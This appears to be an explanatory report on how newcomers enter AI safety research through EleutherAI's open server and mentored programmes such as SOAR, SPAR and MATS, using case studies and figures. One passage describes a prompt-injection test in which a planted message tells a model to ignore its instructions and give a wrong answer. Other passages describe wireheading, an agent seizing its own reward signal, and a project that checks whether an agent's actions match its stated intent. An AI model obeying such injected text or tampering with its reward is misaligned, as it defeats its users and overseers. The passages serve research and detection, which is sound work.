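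Criticism continued after the team announced the work online. A reader called Scott, probably the Scott Emmons whom the paper thanks for feedback, noticed that the paper had no related-work section and cited mostly other safety groups. He listed seven papers that seemed relevant. A team member replied that he had seen almost none of them, "which suggests a big hole in my knowledge", and promised to add more background. Three of the seven appear in the related-work section of the later version. An experienced supervisor would probably have noticed the problem before the paper went online, but Scott's comment came early enough for the team to fix it.

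### Whose paper was it?

Stella Biderman later mentioned the paper in an online discussion as an example of EleutherAI's recent interpretability work. She was describing a recommended three-year, $2.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, so it mattered who got the credit. Another participant was surprised, having thought that people at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had done most of the work and that EleutherAI had only provided computing resources.

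Biderman replied that Cunningham had opened a thread in EleutherAI's "community research projects" channel in June and that the work had moved there. Three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation, an option EleutherAI offers volunteers on any work it organises with them. The server now had a channel for follow-up research, and she believed Cunningham had over half a dozen people working on two more paper ideas.

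Only Sharkey lists Apollo as an affiliation, so the author list doesn't suggest that Apollo did most of the work. But Biderman's account implies that the project started somewhere else. EleutherAI supplied a place to work, computing resources, the models, the data and some of the readers. Conjecture supplied the method and the first results. Cunningham also lists MATS, the mentored fellowship, and says it greatly helped him. Crediting the paper wholly to any one of these would be misleading.

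The follow-up channel was public. Logan Riggs posted a list of open problems with his "half-baked thoughts" on how to approach them and invited others to join, though the invitation was for people who were already researchers. He asked, for example, how anyone could tell whether 20 active features were better than 60, since nobody had a good objective measure of interpretability. One commenter offered more suggestions, wanted to get involved, and promised to get in touch on Discord. A list like this puts some research taste in writing because it shows which problems an active researcher thinks are worth trying and why.

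### What later work did to the method

Anthropic published a study using the same general method shortly after the paper, and sparse autoencoders became one of the main tools of interpretability. Later work has cast doubt on whether they find a single correct set of features in a model. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI reported training autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. Different seeds produced different features. In one large autoencoder for a model with 8 billion parameters, only about 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with the penalty Cunningham's team used were more stable than a newer type. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

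Signs of this had appeared in 2023. In the small-model replication, most features in a dictionary of 512 had a nearly identical partner in larger dictionaries. But most features in a dictionary of 2,048 had no such partner in a dictionary twice the size, though many of these unmatched features were never active. According to the paper, its results give some evidence against a single correct way of dividing up the activations. Other researchers have since found that autoencoders can reconstruct activations very accurately and still produce features that respond to seemingly unrelated things.

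The reassessment doesn't make the project a failure. People with more experience and far more money pursued the same idea, and it led to several years of research. But judging the newcomers' taste by results now depends on when the results are assessed. In late 2023 they seemed to have picked a successful idea, while now they seem to have picked a productive question with a less satisfying answer.

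### The tuned lens

The tuned lens also came from an earlier idea that needed work, the logit lens. A language model predicts the next word by applying a final calculation to the activations in its last layer. In 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, applied that calculation to the earlier layers as well, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but in 2021 nostalgebraist found that it failed on GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's own family of models.

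According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Biderman developed an improved version early in 2022. The project stalled after Ostrovsky started a company and the others were busy, at a time when many of the server's leading members were leaving. Nora Belrose picked up the project later that year. The retrospective says she was "tasked with carrying the original idea across the finish line", which suggests that somebody chose her first problem for her, as a supervisor would.

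The published method is in Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Different layers represent information in different ways, so the final calculation can misread an earlier layer. The tuned lens first translates the earlier layer's activations, h, into

Ah + b

where A is a matrix and b a list of numbers, both learned separately for each layer. Training adjusts them until the lens's prediction is as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. It doesn't train the lens to predict the correct next word, because the lens might then learn things about language that the model hadn't learned.

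The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens. On a GPT-Neo model, the logit lens systematically favoured some words over others, and Belrose and colleagues measured this bias at around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same scale. The team also tested whether the tuned lens used the same information as the model. They erased the directions that mattered most to the lens in one layer and measured how much the model's own output changed. Directions with a larger effect on the lens tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

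In a security application, the tuned lens showed no clear advantage over an existing method. The team added a message to multiple-choice questions that told the model to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They detected these attacks almost perfectly on five of nine tasks by tracking how the model's prediction developed from layer to layer. The existing method, which used a single layer, also did consistently well, and the tuned lens beat it on only one task and lost on two. The team reports this openly and suggests combining the methods. Newcomers have to learn from someone that they should include a strong rival method in their comparisons.

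The author list suggests who that could have been. Jacob Steinhardt, a UC Berkeley professor who supervises researchers for a living, is listed last, where machine-learning papers usually put the senior researcher. Another author, Danny Halawi, had led an earlier study that the paper extends. Lev McKinney lists the University of Toronto as an affiliation, and Zach Furman lists Boston University. Belrose lists FAR AI, a safety research organisation, as well as EleutherAI, so she wasn't relying on the server alone for colleagues. The paper doesn't describe what each author did, so Steinhardt may have helped with a few decisions or guided the work every week.

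The retrospective names nostalgebraist as one of the original developers, but the paper mentions that person only in its acknowledgements, for discussions that led to it. There may be a good reason, such as not wanting to be an author or not having time to finish the work. But anyone who counted only authors would miss the person whose idea started the project.

EleutherAI still lists the tuned lens software among its alignment releases. Belrose joined through a friend's recommendation, took over an abandoned project and is now listed on the staff page as head of interpretability. This is one of the clearest cases of someone rising within the organisation. It is weaker evidence that an open server can train a beginner, because her FAR AI affiliation suggests she was already involved in the field.

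### Alignment-Minetest

Some EleutherAI members wanted to study wireheading, in which an AI agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward is for. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, shows the agent and its environment in separate boxes. But a real agent is part of the same world as the mechanism that rewards it, so it might be able to interfere with that mechanism. The members planned to study this in Minetest, an open-source game engine that resembles Minecraft and is easy to modify.

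The GitHub user Pantyhose-X (2023) reproduced the project's outline in *For more people to learn about the EleutherAI/minetest project*. The main contact was AI_WAIFU, who had also posted the idea about rescaling utilities. JDP was the other contact, and four more members had expressed interest. All six appear under usernames, and the outline doesn't describe their training. It included a request for a channel on the server and a note that the project probably wouldn't need computing resources at first, because Minetest "runs on a potato". The first phase was to last two or three months, ending in December 2022, and to produce a prototype, candidate tests for alignment and a full proposal.

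The outline gave sensible reasons for the project. Most interpretability research studied systems with access to everything relevant to their task, while a useful agent would have to keep track of things it couldn't observe. The main alignment techniques then in use also assumed a hard boundary between the AI and the world, including people. The members also wanted a place for people to interact with agents live. But the possible outcomes included specialised tests, datasets, trained models, live servers and new alignment techniques, which is a lot for a handful of volunteers.

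In July 2023, Curtis Huebner, Robert Klassert, Stepan Shabalin, Edwin Fennell and Delta Hessler published their results so far, according to EleutherAI's blog index. The Decoder describes Huebner as the institute's head of alignment, so the team had at least one senior member. They had built Minetester, software that lets an agent play the game and receive rewards from it, and had trained an agent to break wood.

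According to EleutherAI's account, the agent at first flailed around and almost never broke anything that would earn a reward. The team made it dig all the time, restricted its other movements, and added smaller rewards for jumping, being near a tree and having one in view. With this help it learned the task, and it sometimes left the bottom log of a tree in place so that it could climb up and reach the branches.

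The team's study of the agent was small but good. They guessed from the network's weights that it looked for rough-textured areas and turned towards them, though they admitted that the evidence was "very flimsy". They then fed it screenshots with a tree on one side. When they mirrored the picture, the agent's preferred direction flipped, as they had expected. The agent might just have been responding to darkness, since trees are darker than the daytime sky, so they also tested it at night, when the trees were brighter than their surroundings. It still turned towards the trees. They found a neuron that seemed to detect trees and confirmed that a similar one in the next layer influenced the turning. They acknowledged that they couldn't explain the rest of the network.

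The post contains no experiment on wireheading. The team planned to move to more current software with help from the Farama Foundation, which maintains reinforcement learning tools. They would then record human players and build agents that model their environment. They had to do all of this before they could start on the failures they had wanted to study. They asked for volunteers and said the number of things to work on was still growing.

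Work on the project seems to have tapered off after that, though EleutherAI hasn't publicly explained why. The project's page, *Alignment MineTest*, still describes it as in its early stages, and EleutherAI's alignment page lists it as current. By October 2024 Huebner was writing on EleutherAI's blog about checking models' training data. *Craftium*, a separate open-source platform, now provides Minetest environments with the updated software interface that the Minetester team had planned to adopt.

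The most likely explanation is that the project needed too much engineering before it could produce a result. Volunteers had to modify a game engine, build a training system and get an agent to do something useful before they could study the original question. The work was also outside EleutherAI's main strengths. People interested in language models could use Pythia and the Pile from their first day, but the Minetest team had to build its own tools while the field was focused on language models. A good supervisor might have told the team to look for wireheading in a tiny artificial world first, even if the result was less realistic. The team might reasonably have answered that simple worlds already existed and that it wanted to go further.

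### Hidden mentors

None of these projects shows a group of beginners producing a major safety paper without experienced help. The sparse autoencoder paper looks most like an exception, because volunteers did much of the work in a public thread. But Sharkey, who had helped develop the method, answered questions from the beginning and became the last author. A mentored fellowship supported Cunningham. Riggs had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and Huben had one from Open Philanthropy, so funders had selected them and were paying for some of their time.

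Riggs is probably the Logan Smith listed at EleutherAI on the tuned lens paper, because his email address in the sparse autoencoder paper contains "logansmith". If so, he had already written a paper with Belrose, Biderman and Steinhardt before he helped to lead the sparse autoencoder work.

In their acknowledgements, Cunningham and colleagues thank fourteen people for discussing the experiments or commenting on earlier versions. Five were from the OpenAI team whose scoring method the project used, and another, Arthur Conmy, had led the work on an algorithm it used to choose features. Biderman, Belrose and Huebner also helped. This help was much broader than most doctoral students get on a first paper. The project fits the description of mentor-light learning quite well, except that at least one of the learners also had a mentor through MATS.

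It therefore makes more sense to ask how much supervision each person had than to call a whole project mentor-light. Cunningham may have met regularly with a mentor while Ewart or Huben relied on the thread and their co-authors. None of the papers records this or lists its authors' degrees. An experienced co-author can also act as a supervisor without being called one, sometimes through only a few messages at the right moments. Identifying these informal supervisors would require reading the threads and asking participants which people suggested experiments, rejected bad ideas and decided that the work was ready.

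The project with the least visible help from experienced researchers had the weakest outcome, but three cases can't show that the lack of help caused it. Senior researchers choose which projects to join, and they may prefer those already going well. Alignment-Minetest also had a harder engineering problem and a less fashionable subject. These projects left unusually good records, while an idea abandoned after a week in a channel may have left only a few messages. The three cases therefore don't show how often projects on the server succeeded or how often beginners got this far.

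A project's outcome also doesn't measure what its members learned. The Minetest team formed a hypothesis about their agent, thought of another explanation and ran a test that could distinguish between the two. They may have learned as much about research from that as a team whose paper succeeded.

The cases show more about where the problems came from. Riggs and Cunningham started with Conjecture's preliminary results, and Belrose took over a half-finished method that went back to nostalgebraist's logit lens. Both times, somebody else had already found a promising question and shown that part of the answer worked. The Minetest members chose a large problem of their own and spent their time preparing to study it. An open server can offer newcomers plenty of unfinished ideas, and people who can finish one are valuable. Finding a good question that nobody has posted yet takes more taste, and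 none of the three projects clearly shows a newcomer learning to do that.

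## What the numbers from open and selective programmes show

Three projects can't show how often newcomers succeed, because nobody counted the people who tried. EleutherAI did keep count in August 2025, when it ran its first Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR). MATS and SPAR, two mentored programmes in AI safety, also publish figures. SOAR had mentors too, so none of these figures measures what people learn from an open server alone. They do show how many people want to get into research and what some of them produce when they get the chance.

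### SOAR's first summer

SOAR began with a conversation in the server's #off-topic channel about newcomers who wanted to contribute but had no way to start. EleutherAI planned a hackathon-style event at short notice and with no budget. Researchers from EleutherAI, the AI company Cohere, the research group Apart and elsewhere offered 12 projects.

The organisers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500 in two weeks. After a review that EleutherAI calls "somewhat chaotic", they accepted 142 people, at most 28 per cent of applicants. Any applicant could instead have joined the server and messaged a project leader. Some may not have heard of the server, but others probably had and found a form easier than introducing themselves to strangers.

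Gunness (2025), in *On open-science research labs on discord, and getting more people*, reports that people would rather apply for something formal, such as a fellowship, than casually help with a software project. Gunness has no formal education after high school, took part in SOAR 2025 on a non-research track and later joined its organising team. In Gunness's experience, some newcomers to research servers decide that every project is too hard and leave, although a week's work would have shown them that they could help. Others feel like impostors and never ask. Applicants to a beginners' programme at least know that the organisers want beginners.

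Two of the 12 projects ended after the first week. At the end of the month 99 participants were still active, about 70 per cent of those accepted, though EleutherAI doesn't define "active". If the projects were all the same size, the two that ended had about 24 members between them, more than half of the 43 people who dropped out, and the other ten kept about 84 per cent of their members. This estimate is rough, since the projects probably differed in size and some people may have switched projects. But it suggests that many of those who left did so because their project ended rather than because they gave up on research.

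EleutherAI thought the retention rate was surprisingly good and expected it to be lower the next year. Gunness thinks the biggest problem with programmes of this kind is the drop after the first week, and suggests asking people to complete a coding exercise or make a small software contribution before they start.

### Four papers and 27 author places

Some groups carried on for months after August. EleutherAI lists four resulting papers, all accepted at workshops or similar sessions at larger conferences, and says more are under submission. Three of the papers are about continuing a piece of piano music, compressing audio for language models, and how badly models that handle both images and text deal with spatial relations. The fourth proposes a guardrail against hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Only the fourth plausibly counts as safety research,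 and many safety researchers would place it at the edge of the subject. SOAR 2025 included safety and interpretability projects, but they produced few of the listed papers.

The four papers have 27 author places. If participants held all of them, about 27 per cent of those who finished became authors, or 19 per cent of those accepted. The real shares are probably lower, because EleutherAI doesn't separate participants from mentors and some of the places probably went to mentors. Christian Zhou-Zheng and Nahid Alam, who are each first author on one of the papers, were both mentors in 2026. They may already have been mentors in 2025, in which case participants held fewer than 27 places, or they may have been participants who became mentors within a year.

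EleutherAI says this was a first publication for most of the participants involved, which is a real achievement for a month-long, unfunded programme. Author lists also don't show everything people learned. Eryawan P. Y. worked on the same hallucination project as Ayesha Imran, an author of the guardrail paper. Eryawan isn't an author of that paper, but credits the mentors with teaching how to read papers more critically and design experiments more systematically.

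Charles R. W. went straight from SOAR to a MATS fellowship and credits SOAR with looking like an aspiring AI researcher rather than a "physicist bandwagoning to AI". The testimonial describes SOAR's value as a credential to the people reading an application, though Charles may also have learned a great deal that month.

### Smaller groups in 2026

EleutherAI's 2025 programme offered mentoring, as the 2026 one did. The original announcement, *Summer of Open Science*, promised entry-level researchers the "mentorship of experienced researchers". The 2026 edition had more structure. It ran online for five weeks with 16 projects, and EleutherAI published the mentors, expected hours and required background for each.

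Most of the projects also included preparatory reading and exercises, and all of them capped the number of participants. Together, the caps allow for 26 to 71 participants, with 18 mentors. An average project could take four or five people, compared with about 12 in 2025. A mentor with four learners can read everyone's work, which is hard with 12.

SOAR is for people with little research experience, but nearly every project asks for Python and most ask for PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. The least demanding project takes six hours a week, and the most demanding take 20 to 30. SOAR's beginners therefore already know how to program, much like the early EleutherAI members who wrote about how they joined.

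In one interpretability project, participants study whether researchers can tell when a model has reached a right answer for the wrong reason. To prepare, they write three reasoning problems, each in a plain version, one with a subtle hint and one with a misleading hint. They later compare the model's answers and internal activity across the versions. In a safety project, an agent, which is a language model that can use software tools, receives a rule. It states what it intends to do, then acts through simulated tools for placing orders and emailing suppliers, so participants can check whether its actions match its stated intention.

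In another project, beginners check their mentor's published work. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose had found that sparse autoencoders learn different features from different random starts, and Paulo asked one or two participants to replicate the result and investigate why a later study's findings differed. This is a good first problem because the answer matters to researchers and the experiment is small enough to run on one of the Pythia models. But Paulo chose the problem, and only one of the 16 listings, on astronomy, explicitly calls for participants to lead the direction of the research. Finishing one of the other projects would mainly show that someone can carry out a research plan.

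EleutherAI lists three workshop papers from 2026 so far. Two are about astronomy. The third is about inoculation prompts, which are meant to steer a model towards or away from bad traits, such as sycophancy, before further training. The project behind it looked for a way to predict which prompts would work using little compute. The project plan included writing up a negative or partial result if the method failed, which beginners working alone might not think to plan for.

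Going by surnames, mentors hold eight of the 23 author places on these papers. The inoculation paper's first author, Avyukth Nilajagi, was the project's mentor. Nilajagi lists SPAR and Pitt as affiliations and was continuing work from SPAR's spring 2026 cohort. Some of SOAR's "experienced researchers" may therefore be only a little further along than their participants. A mentor who learned a method last spring may remember what was confusing about it, but has seen fewer projects fail and is less likely to recognise early that one is going wrong.

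EleutherAI's list of 2026 papers doesn't include how many people applied or finished, so it isn't possible to tell whether smaller groups kept more of their members. EleutherAI had watched beginners arrive on an open server for five years, and when it decided to help them, it had them apply to work on fixed projects with mentors. This choice suggests that it had concluded most newcomers needed more than permission to read and ask questions. It didn't test this by running similar projects without mentors, and the few who had already succeeded on the server alone would have had little reason to apply.

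### SPAR and MATS

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is closest to SOAR in form. The non-profit Kairos runs it as a part-time online programme with three-month projects. In autumn 2025, Kairos counted 80 projects and 309 participants in 55 countries, or about four people per project. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects. It asks mentors to have at least as much relevant research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow.

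According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13 per cent of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33 per cent of those who applied to between six and ten. Each extra application is another chance, but people who send ten may also be keener or better prepared. The most popular project had 249 applications and the least popular had five. Mentors choose the applicants and often want a particular skill, so they may turn away a strong applicant who doesn't have it.

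MATS is a much larger commitment. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, usually in person, and MATS tells them to expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who follows their progress and helps when they get stuck. Winter 2027 fellows will receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing and free housing. In summer 2026 MATS had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

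About 2,200 people applied for that summer. Language models did much of the early screening, mentors then considered around 600 applicants, and about 120 received offers, according to MATS (2026). That is an acceptance rate of roughly 5 per cent. SOAR's rate was up to five times higher, but it still turned away more than 350 people.

The three programmes' figures for the second half of 2025 look like this:

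| Programme | Applicants | Places | Guidance | Known publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR, August | Over 500 | 142 | 12 mentored projects | Four workshop papers with 27 author places |
| SPAR, autumn | 13–33% accepted, depending on number of applications | 309 | 80 mentored projects | Over 50 across all rounds |
| MATS, summer | 1,454 | 98 | 57 mentors | 57 of 96 tracked fellows had at least one |

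The SPAR publication count comes from Kairos, which says the programme has supported more than 800 people. The MATS count comes from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) and combines fellows who apparently left after the summer with those who stayed for an extension. Counted the same way, 57 of 75 fellows from summer 2024 had published, as had 12 of 87 from winter 2025–26, who had had far less time to do so.

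A MATS fellow from summer 2025 was at least three times as likely as a SOAR participant to have a known publication. This is unsurprising because MATS fellows worked full-time for a whole summer, most stayed on afterwards, and MATS chose them from a larger pool. The two organisations also counted publications differently. MATS tracks each fellow's publications, while EleutherAI listed only papers that came out of SOAR.

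MATS reports that 75 per cent of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS, earlier put the figure at 80 per cent for those who took part before 2025, and said that 10 per cent had founded safety organisations or teams. The later figure includes people who had only just finished, which could explain why it is lower. EleutherAI has no equivalent figure for SOAR and says only that some participants got into other fellowships, found jobs or did better in the jobs they had.

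### Having no doctorate is different from having no mentor

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave Gunness a list of the degrees held by the eight people who would soon make up the team. Two had doctorates, in machine learning and physics. Two had started doctorates, in machine learning and statistics, and left. Two had master's degrees in mathematics, and two, including Nanda, had bachelor's degrees in mathematics. People sometimes cite successful safety researchers without doctorates as evidence that newcomers don't need formal training, but the six without doctorates on this team had all studied mathematics, statistics or machine learning at university.

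So six of the eight had no doctorate, but all eight had studied at university and half had at least begun a doctorate, usually under a supervisor. They now work with an experienced team leader. Nanda added that fairly few of the people he mentors at MATS have a doctorate in machine learning. By 2026 he had worked with about 60 mentees there. This is good evidence that people can enter the field without a doctorate, but these people had a mentor with a great deal of practice at passing on his judgement.

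MATS applicants are also well educated. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), 2 per cent of applicants for winter 2025–26 had no college education, 35 per cent were at bachelor's level, 36 per cent at master's level and 28 per cent at doctoral level. Between summer 2024 and winter 2025–26, the bachelor's share fell from 44 to 35 per cent and the doctoral share rose from 20 to 28 per cent, contrary to MATS's conclusion that its applicants are slowly becoming less formally qualified. The reported doctoral share then fell suddenly to 8 per cent for summer 2026, but the categories for that cohort add up to only 75 per cent, so the fall may not be real.

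Gunness also ran a quick poll of skill levels on a server for mechanistic interpretability research. It is the closest thing to a census of learners on an open server, but it is still far from one. Gunness put the last 34 per cent of respondents into a single category, which could include complete beginners in Python, though Gunness doubts it does. Lurkers probably didn't answer, although their progress would be the best evidence about learning by reading along.

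The same post gives a small count of informal help, something few people who help strangers on these servers record. Over about three months, eight people privately asked Gunness for advice, and Gunness sent them links and explained what they needed to know. One of them definitely got help co-writing a paper, but it was too early to judge the others.

### Why the figures don't rank the programmes

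MATS tries to choose people who already have some of the abilities it hopes to develop. Applicants to its empirical track for winter 2027 had to take assessments of research taste and technical skills before any mentor reviewed their applications. To find out how much mentoring improves research taste, MATS would have to give fellows a similar test at the end and compare them with people who had no mentor.

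Past publications also help to predict later ones. MATS used application data to estimate how likely each fellow was to publish after the programme. About three times in four, a fellow who went on to publish had a higher estimate than one who didn't. MATS tested the method on the same small groups it had used to develop it, so the method would probably do worse with new fellows. Even so, some of the difference between fellows was visible in their applications, before they met their mentors.

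Applications were less useful for predicting how mentors would rate people. Scores on a coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. MATS reports that, across three cohorts, application data explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings. Selection could still have mattered, because only successful applicants received ratings, and they had all done well at the earlier stages, which left less variation to explain. Height might likewise barely predict who plays best on a basketball team, because everyone on the team is tall.

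The figures for the extension have the same problem on a smaller scale. Of the summer 2024 fellows, 31 of the 33 who appear to have stayed on had published, compared with 26 of the other 42. Six to twelve more months with a mentor must help people finish papers. But MATS offers the extension to fellows who have shown strong research potential, and those whose work is going well have more reason to apply.

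Participants' survey answers suggest that the credential matters here too. In 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had affected them. Better research or technical skills was the most common answer, mentioned by 32, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. People on an open server could miss out on these last three benefits even if they learned just as much. In summer 2023, 61 per cent of fellows told MATS that at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor, while the rest attributed most of it to other things.

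People who are doing well are more likely to answer alumni surveys. When MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 46 per cent replied. MATS now advises treating the results of its 2025 survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect. EleutherAI's testimonials come from five people whom the organisers chose to quote, so they deserve at least as much caution.

The programmes also share participants. Charles R. W. went from SOAR to MATS, Nilajagi brought work from SPAR to SOAR, and a MATS fellow has enough experience to mentor at SPAR. If someone learns to read papers on a server, writes their first paper in SOAR and gets a job after MATS, MATS can count that job as one of its outcomes. No published figure divides the credit among the three, and it is hard to see how one could.

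The most useful missing information is what happened to rejected applicants. For summer 2026, MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list. Some of them must have been almost as strong as the weakest applicants who received offers, and SPAR says that the difference between its accepted and rejected applicants can be small. Following both groups for two years would give a much better estimate of what a mentored programme adds than any alumni survey. It would also identify people who went back to a Discord server after being rejected and learned there.

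## What studies of open-source and crowd research show about newcomers

Few outsiders have studied open research servers, but researchers have studied newcomers to open-source software projects for more than twenty years. These projects publish their code and let strangers propose changes. They also keep public archives, so researchers can count the people who contributed once and left as well as those who stayed. Crowd research, in which a professor leads a large group of online volunteers, has been studied less but is closer to the work done on a research server.

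People usually discover their mistakes sooner in software than in research. Someone who submits a faulty change may see an automated test fail within minutes and hear from a maintainer, who looks after the code, within days. A researcher may need months to discover that a question was poor, and even then may not know whether the question or the execution was at fault. Open-source findings about how newcomers gain acceptance are therefore more likely to apply to research servers than those about how newcomers learn what is worth doing.

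### Becoming a developer

One of the earliest detailed studies examined Freenet, a project to build software for sharing files anonymously. *Community, joining and specialization in open source software innovation* (von Krogh, Spaeth and Lakhani, 2003) looked at how people joined its developers and what code they contributed first. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, the study relied mainly on emails to the project's mailing list. It counted people as having joined once they had commit access, which is permission to change the shared code directly, and 30 developers gained it during the period studied.

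Von Krogh and his co-authors proposed that Freenet had a "joining script", an expected way of turning up, taking part in the discussion and asking to join. People who departed from it seemed less likely to get access. Some newcomers also brought a "feature gift", a large new feature that drew on what they already knew. The study built this theory from Freenet alone and didn't test it on other projects.

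The EleutherAI server's advice to look around, introduce yourself and message a project leader is close to a joining script. Janko Prester's skill with JavaScript and Mohammad Aflah Khan's help with measuring bias worked much like feature gifts. The script is less useful as advice than as a description. *Towards the First Code Contribution* (2024) criticises most of its steps as instructions a newcomer can't act on, such as expressing interest repeatedly.

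In 2005, Nicolas Ducheneaut studied how newcomers became part of the project behind the programming language Python. *A Methodological Framework for Socio-Cognitive Analyses of Collaborative Design* describes one Python newcomer, under the pseudonym Fred, who started in January 2002 and went from outsider to insider in about ten months by joining the discussions and writing code. Successful newcomers typically watched for a good while first, which let them learn the group's norms and see how the experts worked. They then solved problems that others had already identified, and only later attempted anything bigger.

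EleutherAI's members described much the same order. But in software, a person can become an insider almost entirely by solving problems that others have already decided are worth solving, which is good practice in carrying out work but not in choosing it. Maintainers give commit access to people whose code they trust, and research has no equivalent event at which a group certifies someone's judgement.

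How long newcomers take to join a project seems to depend partly on whether they are paid. Herraiz, Robles and colleagues (2006), in *The Processes of Joining in Global Distributed Software Projects*, compared the dates of emails, bug reports and code changes in the GNOME desktop environment. They looked closely at a small sample of very active developers, each with at least 1,000 changes to the code. Volunteers tended to send an email, report a bug, fix one and then get access to the code, which took about 30 months on average. Developers hired by companies to work on GNOME usually started all these activities at nearly the same time and finished the process in less than a year. They could work on the project full days, and their employers had presumably chosen people who could already program well.

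The "matter of weeks" that Phang and colleagues report for some near-beginners looks very short compared with 30 months. The age of the projects may explain part of the gap. Herraiz and colleagues left out people who had started on a part of GNOME during its first year, because those people were building the software rather than having to understand it. Many of EleutherAI's best-known volunteers arrived in its first year. Someone who joins now faces six years of code, papers and conversation, and is more like the people in the GNOME sample.

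The sample also contains only people who succeeded. Herraiz and colleagues point out that people who only read the mailing lists leave no trace, so even these unusually complete archives can't show how many learned that way.

### What gets in the way

Steinmacher and colleagues have done much of the research on why newcomers to open-source projects struggle. *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (2023) summarises their literature review, which found 15 barriers of five kinds: social interaction, what the newcomer already knows, finding a way to start, documentation and technical hurdles. They then collected evidence from practitioners, which brought the list to 58. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024) compared that list with the tools built to help newcomers and found that the tools dealt with only 18 of the barriers.

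One of those tools was Steinmacher's own website, FLOSScoach. According to *Newcomer Candidate* (2020), an evaluation found that it helped newcomers orient themselves and understand how to contribute. These are probably the easiest barriers for a website to lower, because it can tell people where the code is and what to do with a finished change, but can't give them years of programming experience.

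Wikipedia's designers had to deal with newcomers who didn't always realise that almost anyone could edit. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) describes a page that offers new users mentors, learning materials and a list of articles to work on, which they can narrow by topic. The design draws on Lave and Wenger's idea of legitimate peripheral participation.

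All five kinds of barrier exist on a research server, and finding a way to start is probably harder there than on a software project. Software maintainers have a list of known bugs and can label the easy ones for beginners. Researchers have to know what the answer would look like before they can describe a task to a stranger, and by then much of the research is done. This may help explain EleutherAI's early shortage of tasks for beginners. The easy tasks that remain are mostly software and data work.

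*How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?* (2024) reports that most newcomers contribute only once, and that the chance of becoming a trusted member with commit rights gradually falls after a person joins. What newcomers do at the beginning matters a great deal, and those who get commit rights tend to write good code early, review other people's changes and take part in related projects.

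Newcomers who start well may get attention and better tasks, which help them improve. But as with the selective programmes, those who succeed may already have been good when they arrived. That would match the accounts of EleutherAI's members, most of whom brought a useful skill.

### The first reply

*Does the First-Response Matter for Future Contributions?* (Assavakamhaenghan, Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether projects could keep more newcomers just by answering them differently, which would be an easy improvement to make. The study started with 43,398 proposed changes to 20 large projects that publish JavaScript packages. Of these, 12,003 were the author's first to that project. Seventy-one per cent of those first proposals got a reply, and the other 3,469 got none.

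The replies were mostly neutral in tone, according to software that scores text from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The scores ranged from −3 to 4. Phrases typical of the lowest scores included "wrong branch" and "better way", which sound more like instruction than hostility, though a newcomer may not enjoy reading them.

Assavakamhaenghan and colleagues published these figures with a plan for a much larger study, so the figures don't show which replies made people stay. They also cite earlier research. Fewer than 18 per cent of new contributors to the Hadoop Common project continued, and contributors in another study named responsiveness as their most common challenge. Earlier work also linked welcoming messages, offers of help and constructive criticism with later contributions.

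In *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions*, Legay (2018) studied what contributors to three large GitHub projects did after maintainers accepted or rejected their changes. Rejections were followed by fewer later contributions, and people who kept contributing had a higher acceptance rate. Rejection may well discourage people, but maintainers also reject weak work more often, and the people who submit it might have left anyway. Testing whether rejection itself drives people away would require comparing people who submitted equally good changes and got different decisions.

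The advice to reply quickly and constructively probably applies to research servers too. Silence may do more damage there, because a question in a busy channel scrolls out of sight, while a proposed software change stays in a visible queue until somebody closes it. But these studies measure whether people come back, and a friendly answer can keep a newcomer around for months without teaching them anything. The most instructive comment may be a rejection that tells the newcomer an idea isn't worth pursuing.

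### A crowd with a professor

The closest parallel to learning research on a server is a programme that ran for two years at Stanford, UC Santa Cruz and Cornell Tech. *Crowd Research* (Vaish, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes three projects, in human-computer interaction, computer vision and data science, with 1,697 participants from 62 countries. The programme accepted everyone who signed up. The participants' median age was 21, and 74 per cent came from universities outside the world's top 500 for research. Most had little access to research, but only 2 per cent had high school as their highest or current level of education.

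Professors chose the projects and supplied the starting ideas. Each week, the professor set a goal that would take five to ten hours, such as interviewing users, proposing an experiment or building part of a system. Participants worked on it for about six days, alone or in teams, and talked in channels on Slack, a chat service much like Discord. They then had a day to read one another's submissions, comment and vote for the best. The professor or an assistant read the submissions that did well in the vote, discussed them in a public video meeting with the participants who had made them, and announced the next goal. When a task needed close coordination, one participant led it for the week.

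Professors typically spent about two hours a week on this, with more before deadlines, and each recruited two assistants who put in a few hours. Each participant therefore got very little supervision. Someone whose work rarely did well in the vote might never hear from the professor directly, but would still see every week which submissions the professor thought worth discussing and why. Most open servers have no regular discussion like this.

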